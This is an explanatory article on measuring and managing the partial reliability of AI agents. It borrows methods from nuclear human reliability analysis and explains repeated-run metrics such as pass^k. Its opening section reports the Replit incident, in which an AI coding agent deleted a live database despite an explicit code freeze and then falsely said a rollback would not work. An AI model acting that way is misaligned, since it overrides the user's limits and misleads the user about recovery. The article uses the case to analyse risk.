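# When partial task reliability becomes dangerous for deployed AI

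## What partial reliability is and why it matters in use

An AI system is partially reliable at a task when it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, even though the task is essentially the same. This inconsistency can be a nuisance or a danger, depending on the use. Safety engineers have long faced the same problem with human operators, who also do most jobs correctly most of the time. They use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people make mistakes and under what conditions, and much of this method also applies to machines.

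In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in business software, was building an application on Replit, a browser-based platform where an AI agent writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent had received eleven separate warnings in capital letters, by SaaStr's account, and one directive read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. On the ninth day of the project the agent deleted the live database anyway, with its records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand, Fortune (2025) reported. He still lost around 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit's chief executive,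 Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the platform would separate test databases from live ones.

Press coverage focused on the agent's apology, in which it wrote that it had "panicked". That statement is poor evidence about the cause because it is more output from the same model. Two facts in SaaStr's account explain more. Replit kept test data and live data in a single database at the time, and the platform could not enforce a freeze. The written instruction was therefore the only barrier, and it worked only when the agent followed it. We cannot tell from this incident how often the agent did so. A human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error, and here the number of opportunities is not on record.

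### Runs, benchmarks and averages

An AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold, a program that lets the model act. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of checking the results. The widely used benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified has 500 problems that programmers reported in public software projects, and automated tests decide whether the agent's repair works. A run is one complete attempt at one task. The benchmark average is the share of runs that succeed across the whole set. Researchers also call it accuracy or pass@1.

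Most researchers run each task once and publish the share solved. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested how stable that number is by running three coding models ten times on a 500-task benchmark in each of several set-ups. With nothing changed between runs, the lowest and highest average scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A new model that beats its predecessor by two points on a single run may therefore not be better.

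More runs would fix that problem, but even a perfectly measured average doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Two agents might both score 90% on a hundred tasks. If one always solves the same ninety and never solves the other ten, its user can learn which ten not to give it. If the other solves every task nine times in ten, it could fail on any of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes accuracy in general for not distinguishing predictable failure on particular tasks from random failure at the same rate. Measures such as pass^k, the probability that all of k runs succeed, can distinguish the two.

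### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is whether a system can do a task at all, given enough attempts. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on professional workflows in real business software, with partial credit for each step. On one task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, although the testers had reset the software to the same starting state. The 0.80 is still evidence of capability despite the lower score.

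Reliability is the probability that a system will do what is required, without failure, over a stated amount of use and under stated conditions. A pocket calculator is very reliable, although it can do very little. The Qwen model is far more capable, but an office that needed the workflow done every Monday could not depend on it.

Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means how little damage an agent's failures do. If two agents each fail at one task in twenty, but one leaves a file badly formatted and the other deletes the file, they are equally reliable but not equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues count safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and predictability. They sensibly leave it out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average score.

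### Why the same system succeeds and then fails

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature, and uses them to draw one token at random. At a low temperature, it nearly always draws the most likely token, while a higher temperature gives less likely tokens a greater chance. Two runs of the same task therefore diverge quickly. For the coding model DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the median pair of runs already differed at the fifth token. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, and in an agent also on the results of earlier commands, so the difference spreads.

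Setting the temperature to zero turns sampling off, so the software always takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt still often yields different text from run to run, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the result of a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, whose last stored digits change with the order. Such differences usually don't change the output, but they can when two words are almost tied for first place. In one of the paper's examples, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in one run. In another run of the same prompt, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and the answer continued differently.

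The order of the additions changes mostly because of other people's requests. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects how the hardware splits up its sums. Thinking Machines Lab, in an analysis that Willison (2025) quotes, names varying server load as the primary reason that commercial models give varying answers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect on a small model. They compared its top-ranked token at 32,640 steps, once with each text processed alone and once in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps, or 0.19%, and all 62 were near-ties. When they processed the texts alone twice, no token changed. Even a rate this low can affect many answers, because each answer contains many tokens. In their tests on school mathematics problems, without the special training they propose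 as a remedy, 53.8% of the generated texts differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

Many of these differences are harmless, since two differently worded solutions can both be right. Yuan and colleagues ran one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size, with sampling off. Its accuracy on a 30-problem math contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, but with so few problems, a single answer moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

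For an agent, a small difference can matter more because it may change the next command. Bjarnason and colleagues trace a pair of runs in which the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a web programming framework. The temperature was zero and the first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run began a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other began a plan to check the source code more generally. The first run then looked inside a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests. One pair of runs can't prove that the difference in wording caused the different outcomes, but it does show that one run can fail and another succeed after the same first 93 tokens.

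Operators can make a model give the same output each time it receives the same prompt. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving mode that does this by making output independent of the batch, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Repeatability helps with debugging and auditing, but it doesn't make a system reliable, because a repeatable system that fails on a prompt will fail on it every time. Setting the temperature to zero, which switches off random sampling, can also lower the success rate. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. Users of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often can't change the temperature because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, these models do not expose the setting.

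Repeatability also does not help when the wording of a request varies, and people rarely phrase a request the same way twice. In the most extreme example, from *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), a model that turns instructions into robot movements succeeded in all 50 attempts when told to "fire up the stove" but in only 3 of 50 when given the plainer instruction "turn on the stove". The researchers were looking for the largest such contrasts, so rewording typically has a smaller effect.

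The strongest general-purpose models show the same sensitivity. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four elementary questions. The questions in a family share the same logic but differ in names, clause order or picture layout. The researchers put each question to each model six times. For each of the twelve best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on exactly one question and answered the other three correctly all six times. A missing skill would tend to cause failures on several questions in a family. Some variants may be harder than intended, however, since 15 of the 18 models tested failed on the same variant in one family. That is little comfort to a user, because the harder variant looks just like the others.

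### From failure rate to harm

None of this makes a system dangerous by itself. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. *New Paper*, a plainer account of the same research by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, contrasts a coding assistant that occasionally suggests a wrong variable name with an agent that runs an industrial plant. The coding assistant's user reviews each suggestion before it takes effect, but nobody checks the plant agent's actions first.

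Risk analysts traditionally multiply the probability of a bad event by its severity, and Rabanser and colleagues build their safety score on that product. For a system in daily use, two more quantities matter: how often it runs, and whether anyone catches the failure. This gives

**expected harm = number of uses × probability of failure × probability that the failure goes unnoticed × harm per unnoticed failure**

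A hypothetical system with a 95% success rate is used a thousand times. One office uses it to draft routine emails that a person reads before sending, while another uses it to pay suppliers' invoices with only an occasional audit.

- E-mail drafts: 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × $1 = $1
- Invoices: 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.50 × $2,000 = $50,000

Both offices see fifty failures. The benchmark average is the same for both and bears only on the second factor, so the tolerable failure rate cannot be determined without knowing how the system is used.

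"Unnoticed" here means that nobody catches the failure before it does its damage. Lemkin found out about the deletion only after the agent had deleted the database, so that failure went unnoticed in this sense. The agent also falsely said that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin caught that failure in time by trying to recover the data himself. The last factor also stayed low because the data was recoverable. If the rollback had not worked, SaaStr would have lost the whole database through the same error by the same agent.

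The relation is a simplification. The expected value is the same whether fifty wrong payments are scattered over a year or made in one afternoon, though a company might survive only the former. Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors are independent, but in practice they affect one another. The failures that are hardest to notice may be the most harmful. More use brings more unusual cases, which can raise the probability of failure, and people tend to check less when a system seems to work. Suppose the e-mail system improves from 95% to 99%, and its user then reads the drafts so carelessly that they miss half of the bad ones instead of one in fifty. Failures per thousand drafts fall from fifty to ten, but uncaught failures rise from one to five.

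## How human reliability analysis estimates the chance of error

A tester can run an AI agent on the same task hundreds of times to measure how often it fails, but nobody can put hundreds of crews through a real reactor accident. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is therefore designed to estimate error probabilities when direct counts are scarce.

*Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces human reliability analysis (HRA) to efforts in the 1950s to make nuclear weapons more reliable. In 1962 Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, presented the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). He and his colleagues spent the rest of the decade collecting data on human performance, mainly to support weapons assembly. By 1975 Swain had used WASH-1400, a US government study of reactor accidents, to set out how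 to apply THERP to nuclear power. After the meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a refined version central to its safety work. A 2009 review counted 39 HRA methods. Analysts have also applied HRA to oil production, air traffic control and cars.

Most other researchers on human performance wanted to improve a particular design, so they collected data on that design's tasks. HRA analysts needed error probabilities for a wide range of tasks, many of which nobody had studied, so they had to apply figures from one setting to another. Much of the later dispute about HRA is over whether this is valid.

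### Identify, model, quantify

Boring's *Human Reliability Analysis in Cognitive Engineering and System Design* divides an analysis into three phases. In the first, analysts identify the errors that matter by listing the actions a task requires and looking for ways each could go wrong.

In a pressurized water reactor, for example, hot water from the core flows through steam generators, where it heats a separate supply of water called feedwater. If the feedwater stops, the steam generators boil dry and the core loses its normal cooling. The operators' last resort is "bleed and feed," in which they open valves to let hot coolant out of the reactor circuit and pump cold water in. If they fail to start this before the steam generators are empty, analysts call the error a human failure event. Analysts also note the performance shaping factors, which are conditions that raise or lower the probability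 of error, such as time pressure, training and the quality of the written procedures. The number of factors ranges from three to fifty, depending on the method.

In the second phase, analysts model how the error could lead to harm. An event tree starts from an event, such as the loss of feedwater, and branches at each later point where a person or machine can succeed or fail. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Both include people and equipment in the same diagram, because either can make up for the other's failures. Suppose an operator forgets to relieve the pressure in a tank once in a hundred times, and an automatic relief valve sticks once in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, the tank bursts once in 100,000 times. Without the valve, it bursts once in a hundred times. The Replit agent likewise had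 no safeguard to prevent harm when it made an error.

The third phase is quantification. Operators who pick the wrong switch at 3 of 1,000 opportunities have a human error probability (HEP) of 0.003. The analyst has to define what counts as an opportunity, because the same operators will have a much higher HEP per shift than per switch. Rare emergencies provide too few events to count, so most methods start with a nominal HEP, a default value for the general type of action, and adjust it for the performance shaping factors. Boring (2012) gives a range from 0.00001 for highly reliable actions to 1 for certain failure, with nominal values for skilled actions between about 0.001 and 0.01.

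### Task steps in an event tree: THERP

Swain and his colleague H. E. Guttmann published the full version of THERP in 1983, in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small steps, looks up an HEP for each step in the handbook's tables and combines the HEPs in an event tree.

HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, quotes one of the entries. That entry gives an HEP of 0.003, with an error factor of 3, for choosing the wrong control from a group of similar-looking controls distinguished only by their labels. The error factor means that the analyst should allow for a true value up to three times lower or higher, from 0.001 to 0.009.

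Suppose an operator must operate two such controls in turn, and the job fails if either choice is wrong. The tree has two paths to failure:

- First choice wrong: 0.003
- First choice right, second wrong: 0.997 × 0.003 = 0.00299

Together they come to about 0.006. If a second person then checks the controls and misses one wrong choice in ten, each failure path gains a recovery branch, and the probability of an uncorrected error falls to 0.0006. This assumes that the checker really looks. A checker who trusts the operator may miss many more errors, and THERP has formulas for such dependence between people and between steps.

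An engineer can use the tree to find where a change, such as better labels or a more careful check, would help most. Sandia's stated purposes for the handbook included helping users recognize equipment and procedures that make mistakes more likely.

A weakness of human reliability analysis is that the estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides the job, and Boring (2012) notes that there is no agreed standard for this. If one analyst treats choosing a control as a single step and another splits it into three, and both give each step an error probability of 0.003, the second estimate is about three times the first, although the operator does the same work.

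### A default value for each kind of task: HEART

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams proposed in 1985, avoids most of this subdivision. The analyst matches the whole task to one of nine generic types, each with its own nominal HEP. The analyst then goes through a list of 38 error-producing conditions, HEART's name for performance shaping factors that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum effect, which is the most it could multiply the probability of error. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) lists, for example, maximum effects of about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task, 11 for time pressure and 1.4 for boredom.

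A condition is seldom present at full strength, so the analyst also judges what proportion of the maximum applies, from 0 to 1. Each condition then contributes a factor:

**factor = (maximum effect − 1) × assessed proportion + 1**

The HEP is the nominal value multiplied by all of these factors. Each factor ranges from 1, when the proportion is 0, to the maximum effect, when the proportion is 1.

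For a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill, the nominal HEP is 0.16. If the analyst puts time pressure at a tenth of its maximum, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2, and the HEP doubles to 0.32. At three tenths, the factor is 4 and the HEP is 0.64. At the maximum, the result would be 1.76, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the analyst records 1, or certain failure. The analyst has to choose between a tenth and three tenths without guidance from the formula, and the choice changes the estimate by a factor of two.

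The evidence for the maximum effects is uneven, but better than the evidence for the proportions. Bell and Williams searched some 25,000 papers and other sources for experiments that varied one of the conditions and counted errors. Only 180 papers met their criteria. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, either because new evidence supported them or simply because none contradicted them. They revised six and added two: distraction, with a maximum effect of 4, and time of day, with 2.4. Some values rest on very little evidence. The effect of having an unnecessary extra person present originally came from two studies, and the review found one more, in which learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test with another candidate in the car. Williams was reviewing his own method, and his firm paid part of the cost. Bell and Williams nevertheless acknowledge the gaps, and conclude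 that the main doubt is about how large the effects are, not whether they exist.

### A worked diagnosis: SPAR-H

Gertman and colleagues developed SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) for the NRC in 2005 as a simpler method derived from THERP. It has two nominal HEPs: 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do about it) and 0.001 for action (carrying out the response). The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (including instruments and displays), fitness for duty, and work processes. The manual lists a multiplier for each rating, which is 1 for ordinary conditions and below 1 for favorable ones.

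A harder version of the feedwater emergency makes a good test case. The procedure tells the crew to start bleed and feed when the water level in two of the three steam generators falls below 12%, or when the pressure in the reactor circuit gets too high. Two of the three level gauges are faulty and will never show less than 12%. To notice this, the operators must watch the levels over time and ask why two steam generators have apparently stopped emptying. Suppose an analyst rates the diagnosis as follows:

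| Factor | Rating | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | High | 2 |
| Complexity | Highly complex | 5 |
| Procedures | Available, but poor | 5 |
| Other five factors | Nominal | 1 |

The multipliers combine to 2 × 5 × 5 = 50, and plain multiplication gives 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. A few more bad ratings would push the result above 1. When three or more factors are unfavorable, the manual therefore requires a correction, in which N is the nominal HEP and M the combined multiplier:

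**HEP = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)**

For a nominal human error probability (HEP) of 0.01 and a multiplier M of 50, the corrected probability is 0.5 / (0.01 × 49 + 1) = 0.5 / 1.49, or about 0.34. The correction multiplies the odds of error instead of the probability. A nominal HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, which become 50 to 99, or a probability of 50/149. However large M becomes, the result stays below 1. If the action is straightforward, it adds only another 0.001.

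The ratings are harder to check than the arithmetic. Another analyst might point out that the gauges are wrong. Under ergonomics, the manual gives missing or misleading instruments a multiplier of 50, which raises M to 2,500 and the HEP to 0.96. The first analyst expects most crews to succeed, while the second, using the same method on the same emergency, expects nearly all of them to fail.

### Error-forcing contexts

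THERP, HEART and SPAR-H all start with a default error probability and adjust it for context. In 2000 the NRC published a method that starts with the context instead, A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA). Its central idea is the error-forcing context, a situation in which a competent person is likely to err. The faulty gauges create such a situation, because an operator who follows the procedure exactly, trusts the instruments and waits for the second level to drop below 12% will wait too long.

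An ATHEANA analyst looks for such situations by asking how an accident might differ from the version that the procedures and training assume. The analyst considers both errors of omission, in which someone leaves out a necessary step, and errors of commission, in which someone does something harmful. The analyst then multiplies the probability of each context by the probability of error within it and adds the results. These probabilities come mostly from expert judgment.

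Suppose the gauges are faulty in 1% of feedwater emergencies, and crews fail in 70% of those cases. When the gauges work, crews fail in 0.1% of cases.

- Faulty gauges: 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.0070
- Working gauges: 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.0010

The overall human error probability is low, at 0.008, but almost nine tenths of the failures come from one emergency in a hundred. More practice on the ordinary version would barely reduce them. A safety engineer who had only the overall figure would not know which emergencies to work on first.

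The Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, also moved the emphasis away from isolated actions. Hollnagel argued that earlier methods neglected cognition. In the basic version of CREAM, the analyst judges from the working conditions how much control people have over the situation, then uses that judgment to select a range of error probabilities. Boring (2012) thinks the contrast between older and newer methods is often exaggerated, since the THERP handbook already discussed cognition, context and errors of commission.

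### Predictions against real crews

For decades, analysts had little way to check their estimates. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports the first major test, which compared estimates with the performance of licensed operators in a full-scale simulator at Halden in Norway. Fourteen crews faced two kinds of accident, each in a basic and a complex version, although only ten crews produced usable results for one of them, the loss of feedwater. Thirteen teams of analysts produced fourteen sets of predictions for fifteen human failure events, using methods that included THERP, HEART, SPAR-H, ATHEANA and CREAM. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance. The Halden staff assessed the crews without seeing the predictions, and a separate group reviewed the predictions before seeing how the crews had done.

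Crews failed far more often when instruments were faulty. In one accident, a tube inside a steam generator breaks and the crew must find and isolate the damaged generator. All fourteen crews did this in the basic version, but seven of the fourteen failed in the complex version, where some of the radiation readings that normally point to the damaged generator had also failed. In the loss of feedwater accident, all ten crews started bleed and feed in time when the gauges worked, but only three did when two gauges were faulty.

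The predicted human error probabilities for the same event varied widely between methods, even though every team had the same detailed description. Some were much too low for the hardest events. Analysts often assumed that good emergency procedures would keep every crew on the same path, and paid little attention to the decisions crews make while following them. Other analysts correctly described what would make an event difficult but did not raise the probability to match.

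In many cases, the analysts ranked the events in the wrong order of difficulty. Some gave human error probabilities that differed by less than a factor of ten for events of very different difficulty. No method was best throughout. No method was consistently cautious either, which is a practical problem because regulators often use a simple method for a first screening, assuming that its estimates are, if anything, too high.

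The qualitative results were better. Analysts who looked for specific ways a crew could fail, as ATHEANA requires, often described what the crews later did. But their probability estimates were no more accurate than other teams', because they had no dependable way to turn a good description into a number.

The feedwater crews also show that counting successes can reveal little about how well a crew performed. Of the three crews that started bleed and feed in time, two did so because their own actions had raised the pressure in the reactor circuit, which triggered the procedure's other criterion. One of these two had struggled to carry out the procedure, and the assessors rated its performance as poor. Only one crew worked out that the gauges were wrong. It acted with 3% of the water left, and it had that much time only because it had been slow at an earlier step. The assessors also rated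 that crew's performance as poor, because it waited too long after spotting the fault. An automatic test that checks only the final result, as most coding benchmarks do, would have recorded all three as equal successes.

Among the seven crews that failed, two suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore the feedwater, as the procedure required. The other five did not recognize the fault in time, including two that had the relevant trend on display. All seven then recovered by starting bleed and feed between 4 and 24 minutes after the steam generators ran dry, before the core would have been damaged. Most of the analysts had been too pessimistic about recovery. They used THERP's rules for dependence, under which a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. But once the steam generators were empty, the faulty readings showed up as flat lines at different levels, which made the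 problem much easier to see.

With only fourteen crews, the experiment could reveal that an estimate was far too low for a hard event, but it could hardly check a low estimate for an easy one. If each crew had a one-in-twenty chance of failing a task, all fourteen would still succeed about half the time. The feedwater crews were also one operator short, which added to their workload, so the failure rate of seven in ten is specific to that simulator and staffing level.

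A second study, at an American plant's simulator, examined whether two analysts would get the same answer from the same method, which the Halden study was not designed to show. Several teams applied each method, so the researchers could separate the method's effect from that of the people using it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) gives the full account. A summary, *Lessons learned from the US HRA empirical study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues), identifies parts of the methods that analysts apply differently, with different results. Such differences can arise from judgments like the ratings in the SPAR-H example above.

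The NRC responded by building a new family of methods, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), mainly to reduce the variation between analyses. It began this work with the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the US power industry. The NRC also concedes that many conventional methods lacked a strong basis in data, and one part of the IDHEAS project collects evidence on error rates. The version for everyday use is the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. Analysts using it consider separately whether people will detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the decision and coordinate with other teams. This should make analysts less likely to overlook diagnosis, as happened in many of the Halden predictions.

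### Whether error has a probability of its own

Hollnagel and other critics have a more basic objection than poor data. They argue that people do not produce errors the way machine parts wear out, at a certain rate. People constantly adjust what they do to the situation, and the same adjustments that usually make work succeed occasionally make it fail. If so, an HEP for "choosing the wrong control" is an average over many situations, and multiplying it by 2 or 5 does not make it describe a particular one. Hollnagel later helped found resilience engineering, which concentrates on helping organizations cope with trouble. Boring describes its proponents as holding that adverse events are unpredictable.

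Boring, who has worked on HRA at two US national laboratories, replies that HRA analysts never blamed errors on individuals in isolation. They treat errors as the product of circumstances, which is why HRA includes performance shaping factors. He accepts that analysts stretched their data beyond the settings where it was collected, but maintains that the predictions became plausible and valid as data accumulated. He also regards the two approaches as complementary, because an organization that knows the conditions under which people fail can see where it needs resilience. An analyst can identify those conditions without calculating a probability.

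The Halden results partly support both sides. Crews isolating a damaged steam generator failed in none of fourteen attempts under one set of conditions and in seven of fourteen under another, so a single HEP for that task would be useless to anyone who did not know which conditions applied. This supports Hollnagel. But some analysts foresaw how crews would go wrong in a situation the crews had never met, so such failures can be predicted. Boring's claim about valid predictions holds much better for the analysts' descriptions of failures than for their numerical estimates.

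The nominal values and multipliers in SPAR-H and HEART describe people, so they aren't valid for an AI system. There is no reason to expect a language model under a tight deadline to make eleven times as many mistakes. The main reason for borrowing numbers, that people are hard to test repeatedly, doesn't apply to AI either. The Halden researchers could put each crew through the faulty-gauge emergency only once, because a crew that has seen the trick will look for it the next time. Testers can return an AI agent to the same starting state, with no memory of the previous run, and count how often it relies on the faulty gauges.

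## Measures of consistent success

Running an agent on the same task repeatedly gives an estimate of p, the probability that it succeeds on any one run. Each task has its own p. A benchmark average is the mean of these probabilities, so it doesn't show how much they vary between tasks.

### Two agents with the same average

Call the two agents described earlier, which both average 90%, A and B. Agent A has a p of 1 for ninety of its hundred tasks and 0 for the other ten, while agent B has a p of 0.9 for every task. Other measures separate them. The tester calculates each measure task by task and then takes the mean:

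| Measure | Value for one task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | p | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pass@4 | 1 − (1 − p)⁴ | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| Pass^4 | p⁴ | 0.90 | 0.656 |
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)² | 1 | 0.64 |

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work in which somebody can recognize a good result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that it describes the best of k attempts, chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. Most users have no such oracle. A version of the coding model Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick the best of a hundred attempts. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest probability, it solved only 44.5%.

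Pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, suits customer service, where everyone with the same request should get the same correct treatment. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for that purpose. In the benchmark, a second language model plays the customer, so the conversation varies from run to run while the request, the database and the company's rules stay the same. A program then compares the final database with the only correct result. Agent B would have a 66% chance of correctly serving four customers in a row with the same request.

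Outcome consistency, from Rabanser and colleagues, measures whether repeated runs of the same task all succeed or all fail. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 for agent B. Rescaling this so that a coin flip scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1 gives (2p − 1)². An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score is of little use without the average success rate.

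Readers found a mistake in the definition given in an early preprint. Princeton University's *Methodology*, a web page that accompanies the project's results, shows the earlier formula. With five runs, that formula gives 1 if all five agree and 0 for any mixture, so four successes out of five score the same as three.

Which agent is safer depends on what the user can do about failures. Users can learn to avoid A's failures but not B's, while retrying helps only B. If there is an easy and reliable way to check results, B can attempt all hundred tasks, and it will fail four times in a row on only one task in 10,000. Without such a check, A is safer, as long as its user can recognize the tasks it fails when they recur in a slightly different form.

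### Success on close variants

Family pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed on each of several close variants of a task. Kelly and colleagues calculate it for their families of four elementary questions by multiplying the four pass^4 values, so all sixteen runs must succeed.

Suppose the hundred tasks above form 25 families of four. Agent B's family pass^4 is 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19. Agent A's score depends on how its ten failures are distributed. If they fill two families and half of a third, the score is 0.88, and the user could learn to avoid those kinds of task. If they fall in ten different families, the score is 0.60, and each task A fails has three near-copies that it solves every time.

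Kelly and colleagues' results look more like the scattered case. If failures were unrelated to family, family pass^4 would be about the fourth power of the ordinary pass^4. For the twelve best models it was only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points higher, so failure on one question did little to predict failure on the others in its family. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs. These failures are repeatable, like A's, but a user would have to discover them one at a time. The researchers chose questions that some model had already failed, so the proportions may differ in ordinary work. Even so, the argument for preferring A is weaker than it first appears.

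### Estimating the measures from repeated runs

A tester who sees c successes in n runs might estimate pass^k by raising c/n to the power k. The result is too high on average because, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain, this method counts the same run more than once as if it were a fresh attempt. The standard estimators use groups of different runs instead:

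**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

**pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and it is 0 when k is larger than n. The second formula is therefore the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

If a tester runs agent B five times on each task, about 59 tasks will succeed all five times, 33 will succeed four times and 8 will do worse. The pass^4 estimator scores these tasks 1, 0.2 and 0, respectively. The mean is 0.59 + 0.33 × 0.2, or 0.656, which is the true value. Raising c/n to the fourth power would overestimate it at about 0.73. Outcome consistency has the same bias if the tester substitutes c/n for p. With five runs, B would score 0.71 on average instead of 0.64.

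The estimators are right on average, but they can be far off for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent with eight successes in ten runs, and presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. Because k is so close to n, the estimate jumps from 0 for seven successes to 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. The estimate is informative only when averaged over many tasks, or when n is much larger than k.

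Both formulas also require that earlier runs leave the outside world unchanged for later ones, a condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly. If an agent deletes a database in its first run and nobody restores it, the next four runs are attempts at a different task.

### What an average constrains

Agents A and B are the two extremes for an average of 90%. The curve of p^k bends upward, so a mixture of high and low probabilities always has a mean pass^k at least as large as that of an agent with the same p on every task. Nor can pass^k exceed the average, since an agent that succeeds k times must succeed the first time. This gives

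**(average)^k ≤ pass^k ≤ average**

By the same reasoning, outcome consistency can never fall below (2 × average − 1)².

| Benchmark average | Possible pass^4 | Possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 to 0.50 | 0 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.66 to 0.90 | 0.64 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 1 |

Real agents fall between the extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues measured an average success rate of 34.4% for DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold. With that average, pass^5 could be anywhere from 0.5% to 34.4%, and they found it was 15.5%. Pass@5 was 52.9%, compared with 88% for an agent like B with the same average.

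Outcome consistency is not strictly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures that way. They concede that a perfectly accurate model is trivially consistent, but call the point practically vacuous because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. However, even an average accuracy of 95% forces outcome consistency to be at least 0.81, and the best models exceed that average on Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions. The claim of independence is much closer to the truth in the middle of the range, since an average of 50% allows any value of outcome consistency.

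Very low average success rates force a high consistency score, just as very high ones do. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time must score at least 0.96. This may affect Rabanser and colleagues' finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but part of the difference could be that weaker models have more tasks they fail on every attempt.

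*SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to try to remove the effect of accuracy. The ratio is the probability that, once an agent has succeeded at a task, its next two runs also succeed. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.81. The ratio still depends heavily on accuracy, since an agent with the same p on every task would score 0.25 at an average of 50% and 0.98 at 99%.

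A high average success rate guarantees some consistency, but the guarantee weakens as the number of attempts, k, grows. With a 99% average, pass^4 is at least 0.96, but pass^100 could be as low as 0.37.

### What five runs can miss

Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, which is enough to show that an agent often gives mixed results but reveals very little about rare failures. An agent that fails a task 5% of the time will succeed in all five runs in 77% of tests, and one that fails 1% of the time will do so in 95%. Milletarì and Kundu warn that when every run succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so a tester may report a perfect score that appears to have no uncertainty.

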